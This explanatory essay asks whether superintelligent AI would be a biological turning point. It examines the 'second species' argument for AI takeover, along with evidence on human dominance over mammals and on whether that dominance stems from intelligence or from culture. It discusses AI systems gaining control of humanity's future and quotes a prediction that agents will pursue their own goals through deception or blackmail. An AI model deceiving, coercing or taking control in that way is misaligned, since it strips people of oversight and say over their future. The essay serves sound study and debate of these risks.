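# Is superintelligent AI a biological turning point or another general-purpose technology?

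## What does it mean to call superintelligence a biologically significant change?

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical computer system that would greatly exceed the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. Several AI companies are trying to build it, and people who expect them to succeed disagree about what sort of event that would be. Some compare it with steam power or electricity, which spread through the economy over decades and left people in charge. Others draw comparisons from biology. They point out that humans decide what happens to gorillas, not the other way around. If that is because humans are more intelligent, then building something more intelligent than humans could put people in the gorillas' position, which would make it more an event in the history of life than in the history of technology.

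### The terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is an AI system that is far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. A *general-purpose technology* is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg brought the term into use in the 1990s. An *agent* is anything that pursues objectives with the help of a model of the world. Unlike a spreadsheet, a person planning a trip to New York is acting as an agent, because they use what they know about flights and departure times to get there.

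The definition of a general-purpose technology covers use, improvement and invention, but not goals or control. A system could therefore be both a general-purpose technology and an agent. Evidence that AI is spreading through offices and factories much as electricity did does not show that it will stay under human direction.

"Intelligence" needs a careful definition, because one common definition assumes the point in dispute. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On that definition, a more intelligent being gets its way more often by definition, and no fact about gorillas could count for or against the claim. A reader raised a worry of this kind in the comments under Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a long statement of the case for concern, and Ngo agreed that a definition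 in terms of mental processes would be more useful. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses such a definition in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). By "intelligence" he means a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and he expressly does not mean "achieving objectives". Whether beings that are better at those things end up with more power is then a factual question.

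### Three separate claims

People who call superintelligence biologically significant may mean any of three things.

The *ecological* claim is that humans would lose the power to decide how land, energy and other resources are used, and with it their say over which other species survive. The American economist and blogger Noah Smith holds a similar view, according to 虎嗅网's *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026), a Chinese commentary on his essay. Smith thinks AI changes humanity's ecological niche, and expects a network of increasingly autonomous AI agents to eventually allocate most of the planet's resources. His preferred comparison is the European settlement of North America. He writes that asking whether AI will take one's job is like a Sioux tribesman in 1840 asking whether the settlers would take his buffalo. They would, but they were also going to build a whole civilisation on the land where the buffalo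 grazed. Native Americans survived as a people but lost control of their collective future.

The *evolutionary* claim is that superintelligence would change what natural selection acts on. Either a new kind of thing would appear that copies itself and passes on its differences, or the unit of selection would change, as it did when single cells came together into bodies that reproduce as wholes.

The claim of *historical rank* is that the arrival of superintelligence would be one of very few changes comparable in size to the origin of language, and a larger change than electricity.

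Control can pass to something that never reproduces. If a single AI system, running in a fixed set of data centres, came to direct most of the world's mines, farms and power stations, humans would have lost control. Yet the system would have no offspring or competitors, so selection could not act on it. Smith's own example also involves no evolutionary novelty, since the settlers and the Sioux were the same species.

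Evolution can happen without people losing control. Programs that copied themselves with small heritable changes might spread under selection through the world's computers while people still decided what the computers were for, much as wheat, dogs and baker's yeast evolve under human control. Such programs would be a new kind of replicator for biologists to study, but historians might rank their appearance as less important than the domestication of the horse.

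A change can rank high without either of these. An ASI that did exactly what its owners asked might still produce centuries' worth of scientific progress in a few years, and people looking back could reasonably rank it with language. If machines took control and people took it back two years later, history books would group the episode with wars and epidemics. Ngo makes much the same distinction between rank and control in the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, where he writes that AI will probably be transformative even if the argument about control fails, and that AGI may be "the biggest thing that's ever happened". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", reject both the high rank and the loss of control.

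### The second species argument

The best-known case for the ecological claim is the second species argument, which holds that humans control other species because of their intelligence, so more intelligent machines could come to control humans. The research group AI Impacts catalogues arguments that AI threatens humanity's survival or long-term future. Its entry on this one, *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, breaks it into numbered steps. The table restates each step with the question that tests it.

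| Step | What it asserts | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | When humans and other animals want the same land, humans usually get their way. | In what sense do humans dominate life on Earth? |
| 1b | The reason is that humans are more cognitively capable. | Was intelligence the cause of human dominance? |
| 2 | Therefore, if another "species" arrives whose cognitive abilities exceed those of humans, people will lose control over what happens from then on, and most of what could have made the future worthwhile will be gone. | Would greater intelligence give machines power over people? |
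| 3 | AI will replace humans as the "species" with the greatest cognitive abilities. | How do machine minds differ from tools and from brains? What changes when a technology can do the inventing? |

Steps 2 and 3 imply that humans will lose control, but step 2 does not follow from step 1. Step 1 describes one species and what happened to its neighbours, and that single case does not establish step 2's general law about any more capable newcomer.

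Step 2 also relies on two claims that the animal comparison does not support. The first is that a superintelligent AI's goals would conflict with human goals. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, states this assumption in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, saying that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. The second is the value judgement that a future outside human control would be worth little. Carlsmith does not assume that it is always good for humans to keep power. He is concerned with disempowerment *imposed* on people by systems they have lost control of.

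AI Impacts lists three objections of its own. First, elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any obvious sense, which counts against a general link between intelligence and dominance. Second, a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but has no power over people, so the term "cognitive abilities" is too vague until someone specifies which abilities matter. Third, human dominance may come more from how people store and share information through culture and artefacts than from what any individual brain can do.

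Carlsmith addresses the calculator example by considering only tasks that bring real power when done very well: scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, and persuasion. His own argument requires only that systems outperform the best humans at these tasks. This is a lower bar than ASI, because a machine could meet it and still be worse than people at other tasks, such as tying shoelaces.

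Steps 1 to 3 do not require AI to be a "species" in the biologist's sense. They hold even for a machine with no ancestors or descendants, provided it is capable enough and has the wrong goals. Whether AI could resemble a biological species does bear on the evolutionary claim, and is covered under "Can AI systems evolve by natural selection?" and "Would AI be a major evolutionary transition?"

### From Butler to Ngo

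The idea is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines" in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. He described machines as a line of descent that people were breeding, and expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Alan Turing predicted a similar outcome in a 1951 lecture, but without the idea of breeding. He said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

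In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, contributed a mechanism, the "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later retellings often leave out. In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge introduced the question of how the approaching change ranks against earlier ones by comparing it to the rise of human life on Earth. He also objected to the word "tool", writing that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

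The modern versions use apes as the comparison. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, he asked why chimpanzees had never flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named the "gorilla problem", the open question of whether humans can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines with substantially greater intelligence.

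Ngo supplied the name "second species" in 2020 and rebuilt the argument so that the apes carry less of the weight. His version has four premises:

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human ones.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

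He argued that this has a significant chance of happening if people make no concerted effort to prevent it, and that they can still avert it. He was most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, the third, and finally the second. He judged each premise after the first on the assumption that the lower-numbered ones hold.

Ngo's doubt about the second premise exposes a gap in the older versions of the argument. He wrote that humans succeeded not through intelligence alone but also through a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". Natural selection gave every animal in the comparison such a drive. Chimpanzees and humans differ in intelligence, but both want food, territory and offspring, so comparing them gives no evidence about a very intelligent thing that wants none of these. Ngo conceded that his arguments about machine goals might rely too much on anthropomorphism, though he saw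 no clear way to reason about generally intelligent systems without it.

### Proof or intuition pump

AI Impacts presents the argument as a proof that humans "will lose control", without giving a probability. Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, has twice warned against reading it that way. In 2021 he called it "suggestive, but far from airtight". He pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. He also argued that human control over other species has limits, and that intelligence may not be the best explanation for that control. Most important, in his view, chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people will be able to control much of the process that produces AI. He added that this control may still be inadequate.

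Carlsmith returned to the subject in 2024, in the first essay of a series on "otherness and control", with a shorter version of the argument. It says that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He described it as "very far from airtight logic" but said he likes it as an intuition pump, a scenario built to draw out a judgement. He often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

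As an intuition pump, the second species argument supports caution, but it does not yield a probability. Carlsmith used a different argument to estimate one in 2021, with six premises about incentives, training and deployment and no mention of other species. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe of that kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. Ngo likewise distinguishes how likely the second species argument is to be correct from how seriously people should take it, and he borrows an example from Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within the century, people would have good reason to prepare even if they doubted both the message and that the aliens were hostile.

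### Who makes the argument in late 2026

Elon Musk, who builds advanced AI systems, often compares humans facing superintelligence to chimpanzees facing humans. According to 赵's *马斯克最新访谈*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, he told *The Economist* that AI would probably pass human intelligence in about five years and that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten, since it is hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge of people. 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) reports a fuller version from his interview with the writer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October 2026. Musk reasoned that chimpanzees cannot direct humans and that humans could hardly expect obedience from something far more intelligent than themselves. He then softened this conclusion by adding that people do not usually go into the forest to meddle with chimpanzees, and that a superintelligence might have as little interest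 in ruling people.

Even if a superintelligence did not try to rule people, that would be little reassurance. People have cleared a great deal of chimpanzee forest for timber and farmland without any wish to rule chimpanzees.

On 1 December Musk returned to the theme in the first episode of a *Tablet* magazine podcast. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation, he predicted that a superintelligence would watch the wars and alliances of nations and take notes, much as field researchers do with rival chimpanzee groups. He also expects total digital intelligence to exceed the biological total by a factor of millions or more. This measure differs from the superiority in step 3, because a million copies of a mediocre mind would raise the total without producing one mind better than the best human. In the same conversation he cast humans as makers. The headline of IBTimes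 UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026) quotes his remark about Tesla's humanoid robot, "To Optimus, We Are the Gods". Chimpanzees did not make humans, which is the disanalogy Carlsmith thought most important.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reaches similar conclusions from a different starting point. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in 2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that "we will actually see machines meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime". That is close to step 3, but he qualifies it in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki writes that machine intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence", and that an AI only has to surpass enough human abilities, not all of them, to become very useful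 or very dangerous. He also describes current models that operate computers, work with one another and carry out research projects. This removes part of Ngo's doubt about his second premise, since companies do build agents, but it leaves open whether those agents will have large, lasting goals of their own.

People may be used to seeing AI as a tool, Pachocki writes, but some agents will pursue their own goals and will get people to cooperate by bargaining, deception or blackmail (华侨网, *很不幸，我们造出了“异星心智”*, 2026, a Chinese translation of his essay). He expects this because developers grow these systems more than they design them, and have no satisfactory theory of how the values they instil will carry over to unfamiliar situations. Unlike Musk's version of the argument, Pachocki's does not depend on intelligence having played a part in the rise of humans over other animals.

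## In what sense do humans dominate life on Earth?

The second species argument begins with the observation that when people and other animals want the same land, people usually get it. Dominance here means one species' ability to determine the numbers, habitat and survival of others. Nobody can measure that ability directly, but ecologists have measured several of its results, most thoroughly among mammals.

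### Weighing the mammals

Ecologists often compare groups of animals by biomass, the combined weight of their living members, because mice and bats would rank far above elephants in a headcount. They give biomass either as live weight or as the weight of carbon in the animals' bodies, which is about a sixth as much.

In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) combined hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of all life. They estimated 0.06 gigatonnes of carbon for humans (a gigatonne is a billion tonnes), 0.1 for livestock and 0.003 for wild land mammals. In *The global biomass of wild mammals*, Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) compiled population counts for several hundred species and built a model to estimate the rest. They estimated the live weight of people at 390 million tonnes, livestock at 630 million, wild land mammals at 20 million and marine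 mammals at about 40 million.

Both sets of figures give nearly the same ratio of people and livestock to wild land mammals:

- 2018, in gigatonnes of carbon: (0.06 + 0.1) ÷ 0.003 ≈ 53
- 2023, in millions of tonnes of live weight: (390 + 630) ÷ 20 = 51

People and farm animals together weigh about 50 times as much as wild land mammals. Both estimates come from Ron Milo's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, so their close match is weaker confirmation than a match between independent estimates would be. The wild figure is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 13 to 38 million tonnes, which would put the ratio between 27 and 78.

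Critics led by the ecologist Luca Santini used a different method, multiplying local population densities by the size of each species' range. They got 55 million tonnes from 158 species alone, which would lower the ratio to below 19. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, objected that this method overestimates the totals because researchers mostly study animals where they are plentiful. By this method, eastern grey kangaroos would outnumber people in Australia 20 to 1. The dispute makes little difference to the second species argument, because wild land mammals would have to weigh about 50 times the 2023 estimate to match people and livestock, and the critics' figure is far below that.

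Most of this imbalance is recent. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), a press release on two later papers from Milo's laboratory, the total mass of wild mammals on land and at sea has fallen from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to 60 million today, while that of people and domesticated animals has reached 1.1 billion tonnes. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts the 1850 totals for land at about 200 million tonnes of people and livestock and 50 million of wild mammals, a ratio of 4 to 1. These older figures are very rough, especially for wild animals. If they are right, the mass of people and livestock has grown about fivefold since 1850 and that of wild land mammals has shrunk by 60%, so the growth in people and livestock explains more of the change than the loss of wild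 mammals does.

People produced that growth partly by taking over what wild animals used to eat. They also added energy from outside, through fossil fuels and synthetic fertiliser, and bred crops that grow faster. Our World in Data estimates that all land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago, roughly a ninth of today's total. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, a 2023 critique of such baselines, warns that readers have largely ignored how uncertain the prehistoric estimates are. Wild mammals ended up with less than they had before, even though total mammal mass grew several times over. If the increase is anywhere near as large as estimated, it is a bad precedent for anyone who expects a more capable newcomer to leave plenty for everyone else.

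Livestock belong on the human side of the ratio because people decide how many cattle there are, where they live and when they die. The wild side is less clear-cut because people have influenced it too. The white-tailed deer has the greatest total mass of any wild land species, followed by the wild boar. People unintentionally helped both species to multiply and have trouble reducing their numbers. In some areas people now regard them as pests, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *The Weight of Responsibility* (2023).

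### Concrete, gravel and trees

People have also changed the planet's surface by building on it. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) added up the solid objects that people have made and still use, which are mostly concrete and gravel. In 1900 their mass equalled about 3% of the dry weight of all living things. It has recently doubled about every 20 years, and it matched the dry weight of living things, at about 1.1 trillion tonnes, in 2020, give or take six years. Including the water in living things doubles their weight and moves that date to about 2037, give or take ten years. The human-made total leaves out demolished buildings and the soil and rock that miners and builders dig up and discard.

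This is a measure of how much people build, but it is weak evidence of their power over other species. The raw material is mostly rock, and a tonne of gravel under a motorway may have displaced a great deal of wildlife or almost none. The loss of plants is better evidence. Bar-On and colleagues report that the total mass of plants has fallen by about half since before civilisation, and Elhacham and colleagues attribute the loss to deforestation, forest management and other changes in land use. Crops have replaced only a small part of the lost mass.

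### The loss of the large mammals

Human effects on other species began long before farming. Over the last 50,000 years or so, most of the largest land animals died out. Of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammal whose adults averaged a tonne or more, only 11 survived (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*). The survivors are elephants, rhinoceroses, the common hippopotamus, the giraffe and two kinds of wild cattle. The extinct species include giant ground sloths, giant armadillos and a giant marsupial.

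Researchers have argued for decades over whether people or climate caused these extinctions. The case for climate is that many of them happened around the end of the last ice age, when temperatures and vegetation changed quickly, and that climate has disrupted mammal life before. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (Raia, Castiglione and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp cooling about 34 million years ago that coincided with many mammal extinctions in Europe but had little detectable effect on mammal diversity in North America. It attributes the more recent losses to human pressure and climate acting together.

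Svenning and colleagues go further and find little support for any major influence of climate. They point to a pattern that climate alone explains poorly. Large animals died out while plants, invertebrates and small vertebrates lost very few species, and the losses came at widely different times in different regions. Losses were moderate in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia, heavier in the Americas and almost total in Australasia. No comparable extinction had happened for at least 30 million years, a period that includes many earlier ice ages.

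DNA provides a separate test, because the genomes of living animals carry traces of how large their ancestors' populations were. If climate caused the declines, populations should have risen and fallen with the ice ages, whereas if people caused them, they should have come mainly as *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, a 2023 genomic study, found that the declines matched human expansion and not climate. Studying surviving species avoids the gaps in the fossil record, though it cannot show directly what killed the species that died out. Given all the evidence, people were probably the main cause of the extinctions, with climate adding to the pressure in some places.

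Even so, the people who hunted these animals probably weren't deciding whether the species would survive. A band of hunters in Australia had no way to know how many giant marsupials were left on the continent, and no way to make other bands stop hunting them. The hunters had a very large effect on other species, but not the control that "dominance" suggests.

Human control over other animals is easier to see in recent population recoveries. Since the 1960s, the number of grey wolves in Europe has grown more than eighteenfold, and the numbers of European bison and beavers have grown more than 160-fold. Svenning and colleagues attribute this to people becoming more willing to tolerate large animals. Wolf numbers rose because human attitudes changed, not because wolves became better at competing with humans.

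That control is far from complete. Countries banned commercial hunting of the great whales about 40 years ago, but whale populations have only partly recovered. About 47% of mammal species weighing 10 kilograms or more are threatened with extinction, many of them in places with laws to protect them.

### What other organisms do better

Mammals are a flattering comparison for humans. On broader measures, other organisms are far ahead.

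| Measure | Leader | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Total mass | Plants: about 450 of the 550 gigatonnes of carbon in all living things | 0.06 gigatonnes, about 0.01% |
| Described species | Insects: about a million | One |
| Time in existence | Cyanobacteria: 2.7 to 3.5 billion years | About 300,000 years |
| Effect on the atmosphere | Cyanobacteria: supplied its oxygen | Have raised carbon dioxide, a trace gas |

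Even among animals, humans are not exceptional by weight. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that Antarctic krill, a single species of small crustacean, contains about 0.05 gigatonnes of carbon, almost as much as humanity.

Cyanobacteria are the clearest example of organisms transforming the planet without intelligence. These microbes, which have no nerve cells, live by photosynthesis and release oxygen as waste. That oxygen began to build up in the air more than two billion years ago. It now makes up about a fifth of the atmosphere, and every animal that breathes it depends on that buildup. Humans have not changed the atmosphere nearly as much.

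People can choose to wipe out smallpox and protect pandas. Cyanobacteria could not choose to favour one microbe over another, or to stop producing oxygen when it became a problem. If dominance means deciding what happens to other species, cyanobacteria never had it, however large their effects were.

Human control is greatest over large animals, which are easy to find and slow to breed, and much weaker over insects and microbes. About 90% of the world's bacteria by mass live deep underground or below the seafloor, where people hardly affect them. People also still depend on much of what they dominate. *Humans*, a September 2026 paper on the planet's chemical cycles, argues that technology has altered the flows of elements between living things without freeing human bodies from their dependence on those flows. People have a selfish reason to preserve some plant life, because they would starve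 without it, but machines that ran on electricity might not have that reason.

### Has intelligence proved itself?

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) uses comparisons like these to question whether general intelligence is a successful biological strategy. He accepts that humans dominate the planet now, but thinks the fairest test of a strategy is how long a lineage lasts, because this does not favour whatever humans are good at. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*.

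Klotz also discusses the mass extinction 66 million years ago, when an asteroid strike led to the loss of about 76% of species. The survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and burrow or live in water. Mammal brains grew larger only afterwards. He adds that larger-brained mammals have longer pregnancies and smaller litters, which makes their species more vulnerable to extinction.

Klotz's most original claim, which he calls the "existential risk paradox", is that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that creates threats to the species that has it. People went from the first farms to nuclear weapons in about 10,000 years, and can now also imagine engineering a pandemic. He thinks this danger is built into general intelligence because the ability to change the world outpaces the ability to predict the results, so even an AGI that shared human values would inherit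 the danger.

Klotz is right that 300,000 years is too short a trial to settle the matter, but the rest of his case is weaker. He concedes that his examples suffer from survivorship bias, since the ancient lineages alive today are the ones that did not die out. He also compares whole groups with a single species. Sharks and cyanobacteria each include many species, most of them now extinct, and the comparable group for humans would be something like the mammals, which already existed when the asteroid hit. No species with general intelligence has ever existed during a mass extinction. Klotz thinks it significant that palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped animals survive the asteroid, but a trait can be missing from such a list because nobody tested it.

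The paradox may not be unique to intelligence either. Some geologists think oxygen from cyanobacteria destroyed the methane that kept the early Earth warm, freezing most of the planet. If so, cyanobacteria endangered themselves too. People, unlike cyanobacteria, can sometimes see a threat coming. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, a first step towards preventing the kind of impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs.

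Even if Klotz is right that general intelligence tends to destroy the species that has it, the second species argument would still hold, because it depends only on a species' control over others, not on how long that species survives. If humanity died out next century, the giant ground sloths would still be extinct. Similarly, a superintelligence that took control of the planet and destroyed itself a hundred years later would be no better for people than one that lasted a million years. Klotz's argument counts against the idea that building AGI is obviously worthwhile, but it gives no reason to think that people would stay in charge of it.

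## Was intelligence the cause of human dominance?

According to the second species argument, greater intelligence is why humans decide what happens to most large animals. Few people doubt that humans are more intelligent, but they disagree about how much of human power comes from individual reasoning and how much comes from shared advantages, such as knowledge handed down over generations and the ability to work with strangers. A machine could reason better than any human and still lack that inherited knowledge and others to work with.

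### Outwitting prey

In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that humans became dominant through reasoning. Apart from fruit, almost everything animals eat is part of another organism that would do better to keep it. These organisms evolve defences such as speed, armour or poison, and the animals that eat them evolve ways round those defences, but each change takes many generations. People can find a way round within a day, by building a trap or soaking the poison out of a root. The plants and animals they eat can respond only by evolving, which is far too slow. Pinker calls this way of living the "cognitive niche", a term he takes from John Tooby and Irven DeVore.

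Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the cloud of insects at its entrance, filled it with smoke from burning termite nest and sealed the other exits with dirt. They dug several holes without reaching the animal, so one man pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it to make the knot rattle. The others dug where they heard the noise and found the armadillo. Pinker points out that the hunters had inherited some of these tricks and improvised others, and that the hunt needed several people who could talk to one another.

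Pinker's cognitive niche includes cooperation between unrelated people and grammatical language as well as reasoning, and he thinks each makes the other two more valuable. Someone who teaches a neighbour to fish still knows how to fish, so people lose little by trading knowledge, and this trade gives them a reason to cooperate. But Pinker thinks the usefulness of these abilities is enough to explain how the human mind evolved, without giving cultural evolution a leading role.

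Even if Pinker is right, the advantage he describes depends on people inventing faster than their prey can evolve. People facing hostile machines could also invent, so a cleverer machine would have a comparable advantage only if it could plan and act much faster than people could respond.

### Stranded explorers and forgotten kayaks

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that humans may be smarter than other animals, but nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. They credit human success to cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and tools that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent.

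A person marooned in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, would face winter months that average between −25 °C and −35 °C. The Inuit who lived there made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They built snow houses with a long entrance tunnel below floor level, which kept the inside at 10 to 20 °C. To catch a seal, a hunter laid a wisp of down over its breathing hole and stood motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. The Inuit had no suitable wood for long bows, so they made short ones and strengthened them with a web of woven sinew.

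In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed for the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and when the food ran short the men set off on foot. All 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years, according to Boyd's Leakey Foundation essay *Culture*. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He sought out the local Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his whole crew survived.

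The two expeditions differed in more than what they knew. Amundsen had only six men with him. Land that fed small groups of Inuit might not have fed more than a hundred sailors, whatever they knew, and Franklin's men may also have had lead poisoning from their tinned food. But *Cultural Evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter, describes other stranded explorers who could not hunt, find water or make fire in places where foragers had done all three for centuries.

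The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test, because the same people lost knowledge and then regained it. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of their older, knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 reported that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, no bows and none of the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fish. They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the char that filled the local streams. They remembered the missing tools but could not make them. Although they were intelligent and had every reason to reinvent the kayak, they went about 40 years without it, until migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back in about 1862. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. Their new kayaks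 at first resembled the broad Baffin Island type rather than the slim ones of their neighbours in West Greenland, which suggests that they had learned the design from the migrants.

### Knowing how without knowing why

Some inherited knowledge works even though its users do not understand it. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, give the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long leaching and toasting make it edible. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the years, so a clever cook who skipped the most tedious steps would notice nothing wrong. In this case, copying every step is safer than experimenting.

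Children tend to copy every step they are shown. In experiments that Boyd and colleagues describe, an adult opens a puzzle box using both necessary and unnecessary actions. Children copy them all, while chimpanzees mostly skip the unnecessary ones and so get the reward more efficiently. In Fiji, women follow taboos against eating certain fish during pregnancy and breastfeeding, and these taboos protect them from toxins. The women share the taboos but give quite different reasons for them.

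These cases are evidence against the idea that people mainly pass on an understanding of why things work, but they do not show that understanding is unimportant. The Yanomamö hunters had to understand something about sound and burrows to improvise with the vine.

The effort saved by copying others is not enough to explain why culture helps, though it is the usual explanation. Suppose that learning from experience takes effort and copying does not. Copiers do well while they are rare, because they mostly copy people who have learned for themselves, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more copiers copy other copiers, and when the environment changes, much of what they copy is out of date. Copying keeps spreading until copiers do no better than learners, and at that point the population is no better adapted than it was before anyone could copy.

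Boyd and colleagues conclude that culture makes a population more successful only if it helps people create better knowledge. People can do this by copying only when their own evidence is poor, by keeping small improvements that would otherwise be lost when their inventor died, or by combining what they copy. For example, an Inuit hunter might copy the shape of the best bow in his own camp and the sinew pattern of the best hunter in the next camp. He could end up with a better bow than anyone had before, even though nobody had thought of anything new.

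### Toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether humans simply start life with more general intelligence than other apes. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living in sanctuaries or a care centre, and to 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tests involved tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities, and choosing or using tools. The social tests involved learning a solution by watching someone, following a gaze, and working out what a person was trying to do. The table gives the average share of correct responses.

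| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests | About 68% | About 68% | About 59% |
| Social tests | About 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

If humans had more of a single general ability, the children should have led on both sets of tests. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that children have special skills for learning from other people, and that these skills later give them most of the other abilities apes lack. They predict that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills, but nobody could ethically test this.

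The result has weaknesses as evidence about intelligence. The experimenters were human, so the children may have found their gestures and glances easier to read than the apes did. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, so a toddler who already matches them at physical problems may have a greater capacity for such problems. The overall physical scores also mask a difference that fits Pinker's account. The children did better on the three tests of cause and effect that required a judgement before acting, while the chimpanzees did better at using a stick to reach a reward.

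### Large brains without large power

*Homo sapiens* had brains about as large as today's by roughly 300,000 years ago. Yet the people who settled the rest of the world left Africa only 60,000 to 50,000 years ago, according to Boyd and colleagues. Their descendants reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 and the far south of South America by 13,000. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as those of people today but never spread beyond temperate Eurasia.

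Brain size is a crude measure of intelligence, and some researchers think a late change inside the brain, such as better working memory, explains the delay. *The acheulean handaxe*, a paper on how early humans learned to make stone tools, points out a problem with this idea. Signs of modern behaviour appeared at several African sites 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, disappeared between about 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and later returned. A genetic improvement is unlikely to disappear and return like that, but knowledge in small, scattered groups could. The idea could still be right, because fossil skulls show the braincase was still becoming rounder during this period, and the organisation of the brain may have changed with it.

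In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich note that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with limited minds and no cultural learning. Culture may also help explain why human brains grew so large. A big brain takes so much energy to grow and run that a species with one has trouble raising enough young. Richerson and Boyd argue that tools, shared food and help with childcare allowed humans to support larger brains. If so, culturally inherited knowledge is partly a cause of human intelligence as well as a product of it.

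### Working with strangers

Chimpanzees learn from one another, but their knowledge does not build up, perhaps more because of their society than their minds. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) point out that chimpanzee hierarchies keep low-ranking animals from watching skilled ones closely, and that encounters between groups are often hostile. A male chimpanzee may see around 20 other adult males use tools in his lifetime, compared with over 300 for a hunter-gatherer. Young chimpanzees can imitate when they get the chance. Tolerant mothers let them watch at close range, and they copy the way the mothers handle infants, using rocks as dolls.

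Hunter-gatherer families move camp every 16 days on average and often live with people they are not related to. Migliano and Vinicius think this way of life created the conditions for cumulative culture. Early signs of wide networks come from Africa, where people carried obsidian more than 160 kilometres. By 100,000 years ago, people were processing ochre with kits that combined techniques that first appeared at separate times.

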